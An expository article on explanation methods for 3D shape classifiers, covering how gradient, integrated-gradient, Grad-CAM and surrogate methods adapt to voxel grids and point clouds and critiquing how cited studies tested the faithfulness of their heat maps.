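# Saliency-Style Explanations of 3D Shape Classifiers: Methods for Voxels and Point Clouds, and Tests of Their Faithfulness

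## 3D shape classifiers and the explanation methods taken from images

A 3D shape classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the geometry of one object and assigns it to a category such as chair, airplane or bathtub. Such programs are useful in robots and self-driving cars because laser scanners and depth cameras capture shapes as well as pictures. The network computes a score for each category and outputs the category with the highest score, but gives no reason for the result. Explanation methods try to supply a reason afterwards by giving each piece of the input an attribution, a number for its share in the score. A heat map shows these numbers as colours on the object.

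Researchers first developed most of these methods for photographs. Adapting them to 3D shapes was harder than adding a third coordinate, because of how computers store shapes and how networks process them.

### One chair, stored two ways

A voxel grid is a box of space cut into small cubes, each either occupied or empty. A point cloud is an unordered set of points with x, y and z coordinates, usually sampled from the object's surface. In *3D Point Cloud Feature Explanations Using Gradient-Based Methods*, Gupta, Watson and Yin (2020) compared explanations for the two formats at typical sizes, a 32 × 32 × 32 grid and 1,024 points.

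If a chair one metre tall spans 24 cells from top to bottom in the grid of 32,768 cells, each cell is about four centimetres wide. A thin leg becomes a column of single cubes, and a narrow gap between two slats may close up. As a point cloud, the same chair is a list of 3,072 numbers, three for each of 1,024 points scattered over the seat, back and legs. The order of the points is arbitrary, so shuffling them doesn't change the shape that the list describes.

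Papers differ on which cells count as occupied. Wu, Song and colleagues (2014), in *3D ShapeNets*, filled the inside of the object with ones and the outside with zeros. Li, Pirk and colleagues (2016), in *FPNN*, marked only the cells that the surface passes through, and observed that the occupied share shrinks as the grid gets finer. This happens because halving the width of a cell multiplies the number of cells by eight, but the number of surface cells by only about four. Even coarse grids are mostly empty. Brock, Lim and colleagues (2016), in *Generative and Discriminative Voxel Modeling with Convolutional Neural Networks*, reported that the grids they used to train a shape-generating network were over 95% empty. At that rate our chair occupies fewer than about 1,640 of its 32,768 cells.

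The value used for empty cells also varies. Brock and colleagues' classifier uses −1 for an empty cell and 5 for an occupied one, a choice meant to give the object more influence on the network. An explanation method that blanks out part of an input by writing zeros therefore doesn't make those cells empty for this classifier.

### How the networks read a shape

Voxel networks copy the design of image networks. *VoxNet* (Maturana and Scherer, 2015) describes a small one. Its first filters are 5 × 5 × 5 cubes of learned weights, and each slides through the grid two cells at a time. At each stop, the network multiplies each weight by the value of the cell it covers and adds up the products. The results form a feature map, a smaller 3D array that records where the filter's pattern occurs. VoxNet applies 32 of these filters to the grid, then 32 filters of size 3 × 3 × 3 to the resulting maps.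 A pooling step keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 × 2 block, and two dense layers, in which every input feeds every output, turn what remains into class scores. The resolution falls from 32 cells a side to 14, then 12, then 6, so the network locates its most complex features only roughly.

Brock and colleagues' Voxception-ResNet applies the same idea with up to 45 layers, compared with a handful in VoxNet. Its blocks run 1 × 1 × 1 and 3 × 3 × 3 filters side by side, so the network can learn how much weight to give to a cell's surroundings.

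Filters of this kind need a grid, and a list of points has none. Qi, Su and colleagues (2016), in *PointNet*, found a way around this that most later work builds on. Their network passes each point separately through the same small network *h*, which turns three coordinates into 1,024 features. Max-pooling then keeps, for each feature, only the largest value over all points. The surviving 1,024 numbers describe the whole shape, and a few dense layers γ turn them into class scores:

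$$f(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\gamma\Big(\max_{i=1,\dots,n} h(x_i)\Big)$$

The maximum is the same whatever order the points arrive in. Taking it also discards most of the values *h* computed, and the points that supply at least one surviving value are called critical points. The full PointNet does not process points entirely separately, because two small side networks take all the points together as input and compute matrices to align the shape and its features before pooling. With both networks in place, accuracy on the paper's benchmark rose from 87.1% to 89.2%.

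PointNet does not model local neighbourhoods of points. *PointNet++* (Qi, Yi and colleagues, 2017) added them by sampling and grouping. The network picks centres one at a time, each the point farthest from the centres already chosen. It gathers the points within a fixed radius of each centre and runs a small PointNet on each group, with coordinates measured from the centre. This produces a smaller set of points with richer features, and the network repeats the procedure on that set.

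*Dynamic Graph CNN for Learning on Point Clouds* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2018) introduced DGCNN, which connects each point to its nearest neighbours instead of grouping points. The network computes a feature for each connection from the point's own position and the offset to the neighbour, then keeps the maximum over the neighbours. At the next layer, it replaces these connections with new ones between points that have similar features, so points on the two wings of an airplane can become neighbours even though they are far apart in space. PointNet is the special case in which the connection ignores the neighbour. In PointNet++ and DGCNN, unlike in PointNet, a point also affects the features of the points around it. This matters for explaining a prediction because the point then influences the score by several routes at once.

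### The shapes they learn from

The standard benchmark is ModelNet40, a set of 12,311 CAD models (shapes drawn in design software) in 40 classes, with 9,843 for training and 2,468 for testing. It is the working subset of ModelNet, a larger collection that Wu and colleagues gathered from 3D model websites and had online workers check. Chang, Funkhouser and colleagues (2015) reported that ShapeNet, which is bigger, had indexed more than three million models and sorted 220,000 of them into 3,135 categories. Researchers usually work with a subset of about 51,000 ShapeNet models in 55 categories.

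On ModelNet40 with 1,024 points per shape, PointNet++ reaches 90.7% accuracy and DGCNN 92.2%. Voxception-ResNet reaches 91.33% when it averages its predictions over 24 rotated copies of each object, and 88.98% from a single view. A heat map normally explains one pass through the network, so the single-view figure is more relevant here.

CAD models are clean and complete, unlike real scans. Uy, Pham and colleagues (2019) showed how much this matters in *Revisiting Point Cloud Classification*, using ScanObjectNN, a set of 2,902 objects in 15 categories cut out of scanned indoor scenes. Many of the objects have holes, missing sides or pieces of neighbouring furniture attached. Networks trained on ModelNet40 all scored below 50% on the categories that the two sets share, even after the researchers removed the background. When trained on the scans themselves, DGCNN reached 78.1% on the hardest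 version of ScanObjectNN. Newer designs have since closed much of the gap. *Enhancing point cloud analysis via neighbor aggregation correction* (2025) reports overall accuracy 19.1% above PointNet++ on ScanObjectNN, but only 3.9% above it on ModelNet40.

Uy and colleagues also noted that background can act as a hint, since laptops often sit on desks. A network might learn to recognise the desk instead of the laptop. An explanation should reveal this kind of error, which readers cannot detect from an accuracy figure.

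### Seven ways to explain an image classifier

Let *x* be a photograph, *x*ᵢ the brightness of pixel *i*, and *F*(*x*) the network's score for one class. All seven methods measure how *F* depends on the pixels, but they differ in what they change and by how much.

**Input gradient.** The cheapest answer is a derivative, which Gupta and colleagues write as

$$\mathrm{Grad}_i=\frac{\partial F(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

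A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient of the class score with respect to every pixel. A large gradient means that a slight change in that pixel would change the score a lot. However, this sensitivity is a poor measure of how much the pixel contributed to the score. If the score for "car" stops rising once half a wheel is visible, the gradient at the wheel will be close to zero in a photograph that shows the whole wheel, even though the wheel may have decided the classification. Tan and Kotthaus (2021), in *Surrogate Model-Based Explainability Methods for Point Cloud NNs*, identify this saturation as one weakness of plain gradients and their abrupt changes as another. SmoothGrad, a common remedy for the abrupt changes, averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the input.

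**Guided backpropagation** changes how gradients pass back through a network's rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary gradient gets through a ReLU only if the unit was active during the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks any negative gradient arriving from the layer above. The maps are cleaner because the method drops everything that counted against the class at any stage. However, the result is no longer the derivative of the class score, so a bright pixel has no exact meaning.

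**Integrated gradients.** This method deals with saturation by starting from a baseline *x*′, an "empty" input such as a black image, and moving to the real photograph in a straight line. It averages the gradients along the way and multiplies each average by the distance that the pixel has travelled:

$$\mathrm{IntGrad}_i=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

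In practice a sum over a few dozen steps replaces the integral; Gupta and colleagues took 50. The method has a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IntGrad}_i=F(x)-F(x')$$

If the network scores the photograph 0.9 and the black image 0.1, the attributions sum to 0.8. Completeness fixes this total but does not guarantee a sensible split among the pixels, and the split depends on the baseline. A pixel that equals its baseline value gets zero attribution, so with a black baseline, a black cat's black pixels get none, even if their color affects the classification.

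**Grad-CAM.** Here the explanation comes from a late layer of the network. Let *A*ᵏ be the *k*-th feature map of that layer, with *Z* positions, and *y*ᶜ the score for class *c*. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the score over each map to get a weight for that map, then adds the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

$$w_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c_{ij}=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}\Big)$$

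The result is a coarse map, often 7 × 7 or 14 × 14 cells, which software then enlarges to the size of the photograph. This is why Grad-CAM heat maps are smooth blobs that show roughly where the evidence is but not its outline.

**Occlusion** covers a patch of the photograph with grey, runs the network again, and records how far the score falls, then repeats this with the patch in other positions. The method needs no access to the network's internals, and the result is easy to understand. It is slow, as Gupta and colleagues note, because every position requires another run. The network was also probably never trained on photographs with a grey square in them, so the square itself may cause some of the fall.

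**LIME.** Instead of covering one patch at a time, LIME covers many at once. It divides the photograph into regions, switches random combinations of them off, and records the classifier's score for each altered picture. To these records it fits a surrogate model, a simple model that imitates the classifier around this one input. Tan and Kotthaus give the objective as

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\; L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

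where *f* is the classifier and *g* the surrogate. *L* measures how badly *g* imitates *f*, with a weighting π that counts altered pictures more the closer they are to the original, and Ω penalises a complicated *g*. The surrogate is usually linear, so each region has one coefficient, and that coefficient is its attribution.

**KernelSHAP.** The procedure is almost the same, but the weighting comes from game theory. A Shapley value divides a payoff among players by letting them join the game in every possible order and averaging the change that each one makes on arrival. With regions as players and the score as payoff, doing this exactly would take a run for every subset of regions, about a million for twenty of them. KernelSHAP instead samples subsets and fits a linear model, giving most weight to pictures in which nearly everything or nearly nothing is visible. With that weighting the coefficients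 φ estimate the Shapley values, and they satisfy

$$f(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

where φ₀ is the score with every one of the *M* regions hidden. This is the same bookkeeping as completeness, and it depends just as much on what "hidden" means.

### What gets in the way in three dimensions

Every pixel in a photograph has a brightness, so a heat map laid over it always covers something visible. By contrast, most cells in a voxel grid are empty, and a method that assigns a score to every cell will mostly be scoring empty space. Those scores can be valid, because the network also takes the empty cells as input, and the hole in a mug's handle is a useful clue. But viewers will struggle to read colours that float around and inside an object. A point cloud lists only occupied locations, so a method cannot assign importance to a gap.

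A point's input values are its coordinates, rather than brightness as for a pixel, so changing them moves the point. The input gradient for a point is therefore a vector with three components, giving the direction in which moving the point would raise the score fastest. The vector's length measures how much a small movement affects the score, not how much the score would fall if the point were removed. Setting a point to (0, 0, 0) doesn't remove it either, but moves it to the middle of the shape, whereas setting a pixel to zero turns it black. Integrated gradients, occlusion, LIME and KernelSHAP all need some way to represent an absent input, and for points there are several candidates that can give different results.

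Finally, a point cloud has no grid on which to enlarge a coarse map. This enlargement, the last step of Grad-CAM, is easy for a voxel network, because a map of 12 cells a side can be stretched to 32 just as in an image. A pixel's neighbours follow from its place in the array, but Griffiths and Boehm (2019) note in *A Review on Deep Learning Techniques for 3D Sensed Data Classification* that neighbourhood relations in a point cloud are only implicit. Two consecutive points in the list may lie on opposite legs of a chair. PointNet avoids the difficulty because it keeps a feature vector for every point until max-pooling, but the late layers of PointNet++ hold features for only a few centres. Qi and colleagues had already met this problem in segmentation, where the network must label every point. They solved it by giving each original point an average of the features at its three nearest centres,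 with closer centres counting more. The same method can spread a heat map from the centres to all the points.

### Faithful or merely plausible

Suppose a method overcomes these problems and produces a heat map of a mug with the handle in red. Most people would find the map plausible, because they would have pointed to the handle themselves. But the map is faithful only if it reflects what the model used to classify the mug, and it may have used the rim.

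A heat map can also look wrong and still be faithful. A scanned chair in ScanObjectNN may include a patch of floor, and a map that highlights the floor looks like a mistake. If the network relies on the floor, however, the map is faithful and especially useful to an engineer. Viewers can't tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because they can only compare it with their own idea of a mug or a chair, not with what the network uses. Checking faithfulness takes an experiment, such as changing the parts that the map highlights and measuring how the network's score changes.

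The literature does not use "plausibility" and "faithfulness" consistently. Tan and Kotthaus complain, with some justification, that most earlier work judged explanations by human impression. They propose instead to delete the regions with high or low attributions and record how the score changes. They call the result "plausibility", but it measures changes in the model's output and involves no human judgment, so it is a measure of faithfulness, and "flipping score" is a less confusing name for it.

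## Input gradients on voxels and points

Of the image methods, the input gradient needs the least adaptation for 3D shapes, because any network trained by gradient descent can also compute the derivative of a class score with respect to its input. Gupta and colleagues applied it, along with guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, to Voxception-ResNet for voxel grids and PointNet++ for point clouds. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2018) had already scored points with their own gradient-based measure in *PointCloud Saliency Maps*, so Gupta and colleagues' description of their study as the first to analyse which input features matter to 3D classifiers slightly overstates its novelty. Their study differed in applying the standard image methods directly and examining both formats side by side.

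They trained both networks on ModelNet40. Their own rewrite of Voxception-ResNet reached 87.77% accuracy, and PointNet++, for which they kept the original code, reached 90.2%. Their baseline for integrated gradients on voxels was an empty grid. They specify no baseline for point clouds, where the choice is harder because an empty cloud has no points to move along a path, and putting all the points at the origin is a doubtful substitute.

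### What the maps looked like

On PointNet++, the plain gradients were larger at edges and corners than on flat surfaces. They also varied from point to point along the same surface, which Gupta and colleagues took as a sign of noise. Guided backpropagation gave somewhat more even maps, with high values on distinctive parts such as the stand of a television and the tap of a bathtub. Gupta and colleagues found the integrated gradients clearest, with high values at edges and corners and low values on flat surfaces.

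The plain gradients on Voxception-ResNet were much noisier, because empty cells received gradient as well as occupied ones. To reduce the noise, Gupta and colleagues multiplied each voxel's gradient by its input value and called the result a masked gradient. On a cup, the masked map highlighted the handle and the overall shape. Integrated gradients highlighted mostly the same voxels and assigned almost no attribution to empty space.

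They also drew integrated-gradient maps for some of PointNet++'s mistakes, such as plants it labelled as flower pots and tables it labelled as desks. They concluded that a person could have made the same mistakes because the classes are so similar. That seems right, but it can be seen from the objects alone, so it's unclear what the maps added.

All these judgments came from looking at pictures of example shapes. Gupta and colleagues did not remove the highlighted parts to see whether the score fell, and they left systematic measurement to future work. Tan and Kotthaus objected to judging by eye, and also objected that the study's sparse maps of edges and corners carry little meaning. The second objection is about plausibility rather than faithfulness, since a network may really recognise chairs by their corners.

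Gupta and colleagues also cut Voxception-ResNet to 5% of its parameters. After one more pass through the training data, its accuracy was 87.18%, compared with 87.77% before the cut. The network can therefore do without most of its weights, but this does not show which voxels a prediction depends on.

### Why empty cells receive gradient

If a voxel's input value is 0 for empty and 1 for occupied, its gradient *g* is the rate at which the class score changes as that value increases. Filling an empty cell should therefore change the score by about *g*, and emptying an occupied one should change it by about −*g*. These are linear estimates, and because the network was trained only on zeros and ones, the slope at 0 may be a poor guide to the score at 1.

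Empty cells are involved at all because of the weighted sum that each filter in the first layer computes:

$$z=\sum_i w_i x_i+b,\qquad \frac{\partial z}{\partial x_i}=w_i$$

An empty cell has *x*ᵢ = 0 and adds nothing to *z*, but the derivative of *z* with respect to *x*ᵢ is *w*ᵢ whether the cell is empty or occupied. In a grid that is 95% empty, an unmasked gradient map therefore has nineteen values in empty space for every value on the object.

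Some of those values are informative, such as a strongly negative gradient in the hollow of a cup, because filling the hollow would make the cup look like a solid block. Others may be erratic variation of the kind seen in gradient maps of photographs, which the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still describes as noisy. A viewer who sees only a cloud of colours cannot tell the two apart.

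Multiplying the gradient by the input doesn't separate real evidence from noise. If empty cells are 0 and occupied cells are 1, the product is zero in every empty cell and equal to the gradient in every occupied one. This erases any real evidence in empty cells, such as those in the hollow of a cup, and leaves the occupied cells as noisy as before. The product is still a sensible choice for drawing a readable picture, and in each occupied cell it estimates how far the score would fall if that cell alone became empty.

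Integrated gradients also give every empty cell zero attribution if the baseline is an empty grid. The cell's value then equals its baseline value, so its attribution is zero whatever its gradients are.

Gupta and colleagues nevertheless report that integrated gradients gave some empty voxels a small importance, which is puzzling because the formula should give them none. The coding of the voxels could be responsible. If the rewritten network kept Brock and colleagues' values of −1 for empty and 5 for occupied while the baseline was a grid of zeros, each empty cell would differ from the baseline by −1 and each occupied cell by 5, so empty space would receive faint attributions. This is only a guess, because Gupta and colleagues do not state their coding. The coding also affects the masked maps. With −1 and 5, multiplying the gradient by the input reverses its sign in empty cells and makes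 it five times larger in occupied ones, but does not erase it in either.

It would also be a mistake to treat the overlap between the masked maps and the integrated gradients as two methods confirming each other. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that the two are identical when the baseline is zero and the model is nonnegatively homogeneous, which means that

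$$F(\alpha x)=\alpha F(x)\quad\text{for every }\alpha\ge 0$$

In a ReLU network without bias terms, the gradient is the same everywhere on the straight line from zero to the input, so averaging it along the line gives the same result as computing it at the input. The original Voxception-ResNet contains normalisation layers and a smoother variant of the ReLU, so its two maps can differ. Still, both maps start from the same gradients and multiply them by similar factors, so some agreement was to be expected.

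### Three derivatives for one point

For a point, whose gradient has three components, a small displacement **d** changes the score by about

$$\Delta F\approx g\cdot d=g_x d_x+g_y d_y+g_z d_z$$

A heat map has room for only one number per point, so someone has to decide how to combine the three. Adding them up is the simplest way. Another is to take the norm, the length of the gradient vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared components. The two can disagree completely, as three invented points show:

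| Point | Gradient | Sum | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, −1, 0) | 0 | 1.41 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 0.87 |
| C | (−1, −1, 0) | −2 | 1.41 |

In a map of sums, point A looks irrelevant, B supports the class and C counts against it. In a map of norms, A and C tie for the most important point and B comes last. A looks irrelevant in the first map only because summing cancels its x and y components. Moving A by 0.01 along the x-axis raises the score by about 0.01, and moving it the same distance along the y-axis lowers the score by as much.

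The sum is the rate of change when a point moves equally far along all three axes, a direction that has no special meaning for a chair. If we turn the coordinate axes by 45 degrees around the vertical, with the chair and the network's behaviour unchanged, A's gradient becomes (1.41, 0, 0) and its sum rises from 0 to 1.41. Turning the axes the other way gives a sum of −1.41. The norm stays at 1.41 throughout, which makes it the better measure of sensitivity. But the norm is never negative, so it can't separate points that support the class from points that oppose it.

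Tan and Kotthaus sum the three coordinate attributions when they describe their surrogate method, and note that other ways of combining them affect the explanation and deserve study. If they also summed the coordinates for their gradient maps, that may partly explain why plain gradients did poorly in their deletion test. Gupta and colleagues do not state how they combine the coordinates, so a blue point in one of their PointNet++ maps could be a point that hardly affects the score, or a point like A.

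### The choice of origin

A third way to combine the gradient's components is to multiply each one by the matching coordinate and add the three products. This method, gradient times input, gives a signed result, unlike the other two. The result estimates how much the score would fall if the point moved to the origin. The origin is just a chosen location, so it doesn't represent absence the way 0 does for a voxel.

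Suppose point A is at (0.5, 0.5, 0). Its product is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. If we shift the origin by one unit so that the same point has the coordinates (1.5, 0.5, 0), and adjust the network to give the same scores as before, the product becomes 1.5 − 0.5 = 1. The point now appears important instead of irrelevant, although neither the object nor the prediction has changed.

Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, demonstrated this effect on images of handwritten digits. They trained a network on pixels coded from 0 to 1, then built a second network for the same pixels coded from −1 to 0. The second had identical weights, and only the constants in its first layer differed, by just enough to cancel the shift:

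$$b_2=b_1-w^{T}m$$

where *m* is the amount added to every input. The two networks give the same output for every digit and have the same gradients. Accordingly, the plain gradient maps and guided backpropagation maps were identical for both. The maps of gradient times input differed, and so did integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros.

Integrated gradients gave matching maps when the baseline was a black image in each encoding, because the baseline then shifted with the data. But using a black baseline worked only for a uniform shift. When Kindermans and colleagues added an image of a checkered box to every input and corrected the constants again, the box appeared in the heat map even with the black baseline.

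The same cancellation works for a point network whose first layer applies the same weights to every point, as PointNet does without its alignment networks. With this cancellation, moving the origin changes the gradient-times-input map but not the predictions.

Zheng and colleagues avoid this by tying the origin to the shape. They consider gradients in the original x, y and z coordinates problematic because these depend on the angle of view. Instead they take the median of each coordinate as the centre *c* of the shape and measure how the training loss *L*, which rises as the prediction gets worse, changes as a point moves towards or away from it. With *r*ᵢ as the point's distance from the centre, the score is

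$$s_i=-\,r_i^{\alpha}\,(x_i-c)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}$$

This score is gradient times input with a chosen origin and an extra weight for distance. The centre moves with the shape, so the problem that Kindermans and colleagues found with uniform shifts does not arise, but the choice of centre still affects the map. Zheng and colleagues set α to 1, which makes the score grow with the square of the distance from the centre for points where the loss is equally sensitive to a small step outward. The tip of an airplane's wing would then get four times the score of a point halfway along it. A point that affects the loss only when it moves sideways, at a constant distance from the centre, gets a score of zero.

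### Edges and corners

The distance factor in integrated gradients complicates the most quoted result of Gupta and colleagues, that gradient methods highlight edges and corners. On many objects, the corners are also the points farthest from the centre. If the baseline puts every point at the centre, integrated gradients would highlight corners even if the network's accumulated gradients were equally large all over the shape. The distance factor can't be the whole explanation, because Gupta and colleagues also saw the pattern in plain gradients, which don't include it.

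*InfoCons* (2025), which proposes a different way to find critical parts of point clouds, also reports that gradient-based methods tend to select clusters of points at the corners of a shape, even when the networks have very different architectures. This may be because all these networks rely on corners, but it could equally be because the gradient favours corners whatever the network relies on.

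Small gradients on a flat surface show that the score is insensitive to small movements of single points there, but not that the network could recognise the shape without that surface. Suppose 400 of a table's 1,024 points lie on its top. Sliding one of them slightly within the plane of the top leaves the surface unchanged, and if it rises by a millimetre, the other 399 still form a flat top. Each point therefore has a small gradient, yet the network might well fail to recognise the table if the whole top disappeared. A point at a corner has fewer substitutes, and moving it changes the outline. *Fast and Simple Explainability for Point Cloud Networks* (Levi and Gilboa, 2024) proves that max-pooling in PointNet can also leave a point with a gradient of exactly zero.

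Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019) provide better evidence in *Visualizing Point Cloud Classifiers by Curvature Smoothing* by changing the edges themselves. Their algorithm rounds off parts of a point cloud. It fits a plane to each point's neighbours and moves the point towards that plane, then pushes points outward so that the shape doesn't shrink. After many rounds, a closed shape approaches a sphere. They searched for the smallest set of points whose smoothing would ruin the prediction of PointConv, a network that adapts image filters to point clouds.

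On one car, smoothing the selected points cut the network's confidence from 1.00 to 0.09, while smoothing as much as possible of the rest left it at 0.99. For a radio, confidence fell from 0.77 to 0.02, while smoothing the rest raised it to 0.92. These scores were measured on altered shapes, so they don't depend on anyone's reading of a gradient map. They independently support Gupta and colleagues' claim that edges and corners matter, at least for this network. The experiment doesn't support their other claim, that flat surfaces contribute little, because it could hardly have shown that a flat panel was important. The middle of a flat panel has no curvature to remove, so smoothing leaves it nearly unchanged.

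### Architectural forms at a finer resolution

Researchers still use plain gradients on voxels. In *ArchShapeNet*, Yin, Zhong and colleagues (2025) trained a 3D convolutional network to distinguish building forms designed by architects from forms generated by EvoMass, a plugin for architectural design software. They collected 2,000 forms of each kind, with the human designs coming from 28 architects, and converted them all to grids of 128 × 128 × 128 cells. Each grid has about 2.1 million cells, 64 times as many as each of Gupta and colleagues' grids.

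Their heat maps use the gradient of the class score at each voxel. They take the absolute value or the square, rescale the results so that the smallest value in each map becomes 0 and the largest becomes 1, and display a slice or the largest value along each line of sight. The familiar pattern appeared again. Sharp corners, edges and places where concave and convex surfaces meet ranked highest, and large flat or regular areas ranked lowest. (Their colours run the opposite way from Gupta and colleagues': dark blue marks the most important regions and dark red the least.)

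To test the classifier, Yin and colleagues asked 16 experts, eight doctoral students in architecture and eight experienced architects, to sort 200 sets of forms, and compared their answers with the classifier's. The published accuracies are 94.29% for the classifier and 77.5% for the experts, but the counts in the same paper give 96.25% (385 of 400 correct) and 84% (336 of 400). The published figures match the share of forms labelled "machine" that really came from the plugin, so the two measures were probably swapped. By the counts, the classifier is still more accurate than the experts, but by about 12 percentage points instead of 17.

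The heat maps had no comparable test. Yin and colleagues interpreted them by eye, without deleting the highlighted regions or checking whether a network with random weights would produce similar maps. They still write that the maps validate the basis of the network's classifications. Based on the maps, they suggest that generative plugins should add irregularity, more variation between concave and convex surfaces, and more detail at the edges, so that the results look more like an architect's work.

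The maps don't justify this advice, because they use the absolute value of the gradient, which removes its sign. A highlighted corner may push the score towards "architect" or towards "plugin". If the scores are the network's output probabilities, the maps for the two classes are identical, because two probabilities that sum to one have gradients that differ only in sign. These maps can show that the prediction is sensitive to a corner, but not that more corners would make a building look more human. Yin and colleagues could have tested whether more corners have that effect by adding corners to some of the plugin's forms and running the classifier again.

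## Class activation maps in three dimensions

Unlike Yin and colleagues' maps of architectural forms, Grad-CAM keeps the sign of the gradient. It also uses a late layer of the network, where each feature responds to a region larger than a single voxel or point, so its heat maps tend to cover whole parts of the shape. The method carries over from photographs to voxel grids almost unchanged, but a point cloud has no grid along which to stretch the coarse map to the size of the input.

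### Drilled holes on a voxel grid

Balu, Ghadai and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN*, introduced the voxel version, 3D-GradCAM, to find out which feature of a machine part had led a network to judge it impossible to manufacture. The network takes a CAD model as a grid of 64 × 64 × 64 cells and outputs the probability that a workshop could make the part. They trained it on five-inch cubes, each with one drilled hole between 0.1 and 1 inch wide, and took the labels from four rules:

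- A hole must be less than five times as deep as it is wide.
- A hole that goes right through may be up to ten times as deep as it is wide, because the drill can come in from both sides.
- The material around the hole must be at least half a diameter thick.
- More than half a diameter of material must remain beyond the bottom of the hole.

To draw a map, they apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer. The formula is the one for photographs with a third spatial index, *k*, so *l* now numbers the feature maps:

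$$\alpha_l=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j,k}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^l_{ijk}},\qquad L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_l \alpha_l A^l\Big)$$

Linear interpolation then stretches *L* to 64 cells a side, and a volume renderer draws it together with the part.

Yoo and Kang (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Manufacturing Cost Estimation and Machining Feature Visualization*, describe the stretching more fully. Their network predicts the price of a machined part from a grid of 32 voxels a side, so it isn't a classifier, but the mapping works the same way. They interpolate across the rows and columns of each slice and then between slices. If the coarse map has five cells a side, each cell covers about 260 voxels of the input. Interpolation smooths the transitions between cells but can't add detail missing from the late layer. The narrowest hole in the drilling study is barely wider than one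 voxel, so a coarse map can at best place a blob over it.

A three-dimensional class activation map can be displayed in different ways. Yoo and Kang keep only the part of the map that coincides with the object. A drilled hole is empty space, so this leaves colour on the walls of the hole and none inside it. Balu and colleagues' renderer sends a ray through the grid for each pixel on the screen and adds up the values sampled along it. This can show heat inside the hole, but a long stretch of weak values can look the same as a short stretch of strong ones. For example, ten samples of 0.1 produce the same colour as two samples of 0.5. The colours can also change when the viewer rotates the part.

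The gradients for the two classes are equal and opposite, as they were for "architect" and "plugin". Grad-CAM keeps their sign, so the weighted sum for "not manufacturable" is the negative of the sum for "manufacturable". After the ReLU, no cell of the coarse map can be positive for both classes.

### Checking the maps against the drilling rules

This is an unusually good test case for heat maps because the known rules give the correct reason for each part's label. Balu and colleagues printed eight maps, each next to the rule that applied to the part. They report that the maps located a hole too close to a side face, a hole at the corner of an L-shaped block, and a hole near the edge of a cylinder.

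They checked this by eye, and most of the eight examples were too easy. In a cube with one hole, the only other things to highlight are the cube's faces and edges. The most informative example is a block with two holes on different faces, only one of which breaks a rule, but they don't discuss that map.

The network also classified all eight parts correctly, which is not typical of it. Six of the eight are L-shaped blocks, cylinders or parts with two holes, and on a test set of such shapes the three versions of the network scored between 64% and 66%. On parts closer to the training data, the version that received only the voxels scored 71%, but it did much worse on the parts that can't be made, which are the ones an engineer would mainly want maps for. The published table lists 17 false positives and 176 false negatives, but these must be swapped to fit the stated total of 408 manufacturable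 parts. With that correction, the network caught only 90 of the 266 parts that couldn't be made. Adding the direction of the surface at each boundary voxel raised this to 201.

Even when a map highlights the right hole, it doesn't show which rule the hole breaks, because a hole that is too deep and one that is too near the edge are both simply red. In two of the eight rows, the printed reason states the depth rule backwards, describing a bad hole as less than five times as deep as it is wide and a good pair as more than five times. These are probably slips, but a heat map could not have revealed them. A better check would have been to fill in the highlighted hole, or move it away from the edge, and run the network again, which is easy to do with synthetic parts.

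Balu and colleagues also write that the map correctly identifies the bad hole and that the network "as a result" rejects the part. But the network computes its score first, and the map comes from the gradients of that score. In a shorter paper, *Learning and Visualizing Localized Geometric Features Using 3D-CNN* (2017), Ghadai, Balu and colleagues go further, concluding from the same kind of evidence that 3D-GradCAM "eliminates the black box notion".

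The journal version, *Learning localized features in 3D CAD models for manufacturability analysis* (Ghadai, Balu and colleagues, 2018), adds a harder case, a realistic component with many holes. Some holes break a rule, some don't, one is borderline, and two are acceptable separately but too close to each other. On a part like this, a map can visibly highlight the wrong hole. The close pair is hard for any attribution method because neither hole breaks a rule by itself.

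Schönhof, Werner and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Visualization within an Automated Design Assessment leveraging Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, applied Grad-CAM to networks that rate how easily a robot could grip, orient or separate a component. They showed its maps alongside those from LIME, a gradient method and layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes the output score backward through the network in proportion to each neuron's contribution. The ratings came from interviews with experts and covered only about 200 component models, so there was no rule to check the maps against. The study presents the maps without scoring them and leaves their interpretation to future work.

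### Late layers without a grid

Some point networks need no enlargement. PointNet keeps a feature vector for every point right up to max-pooling, so Grad-CAM can give each point *i* its own value:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{n'}\sum_{i=1}^{n'}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_i^k},\qquad L_i=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k A_i^k\Big)$$

Here *A*ᵢᵏ is the *k*-th feature of point *i*, and *n*′ is the number of points in the layer. *Pointcloud grad CAM* (Struhs) provides code that adapts Grad-CAM to PointNet. DGCNN also keeps a vector for every point, so the same formula applies.

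Grad-CAM is harder to apply to PointNet++ because the network downsamples the cloud, in a typical version to 512 centres and then to 128. With an input of 1,024 points, Grad-CAM at the last of these layers yields values for only 128 points, leaving the other 896 without one.

Each centre in PointNet++ has x, y and z coordinates, so a program can scale up a class activation map by looking up which centres lie near a given point. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Point Clouds using Gradient-based Visualisations* (Tayyub, Sarmad and Schönborn, 2022) therefore overstates the problem when it calls this scaling infeasible on the grounds that the points have no order and nobody knows exactly which of them belong to which feature. Qi and colleagues had already used nearby centres to spread features to points for segmentation.

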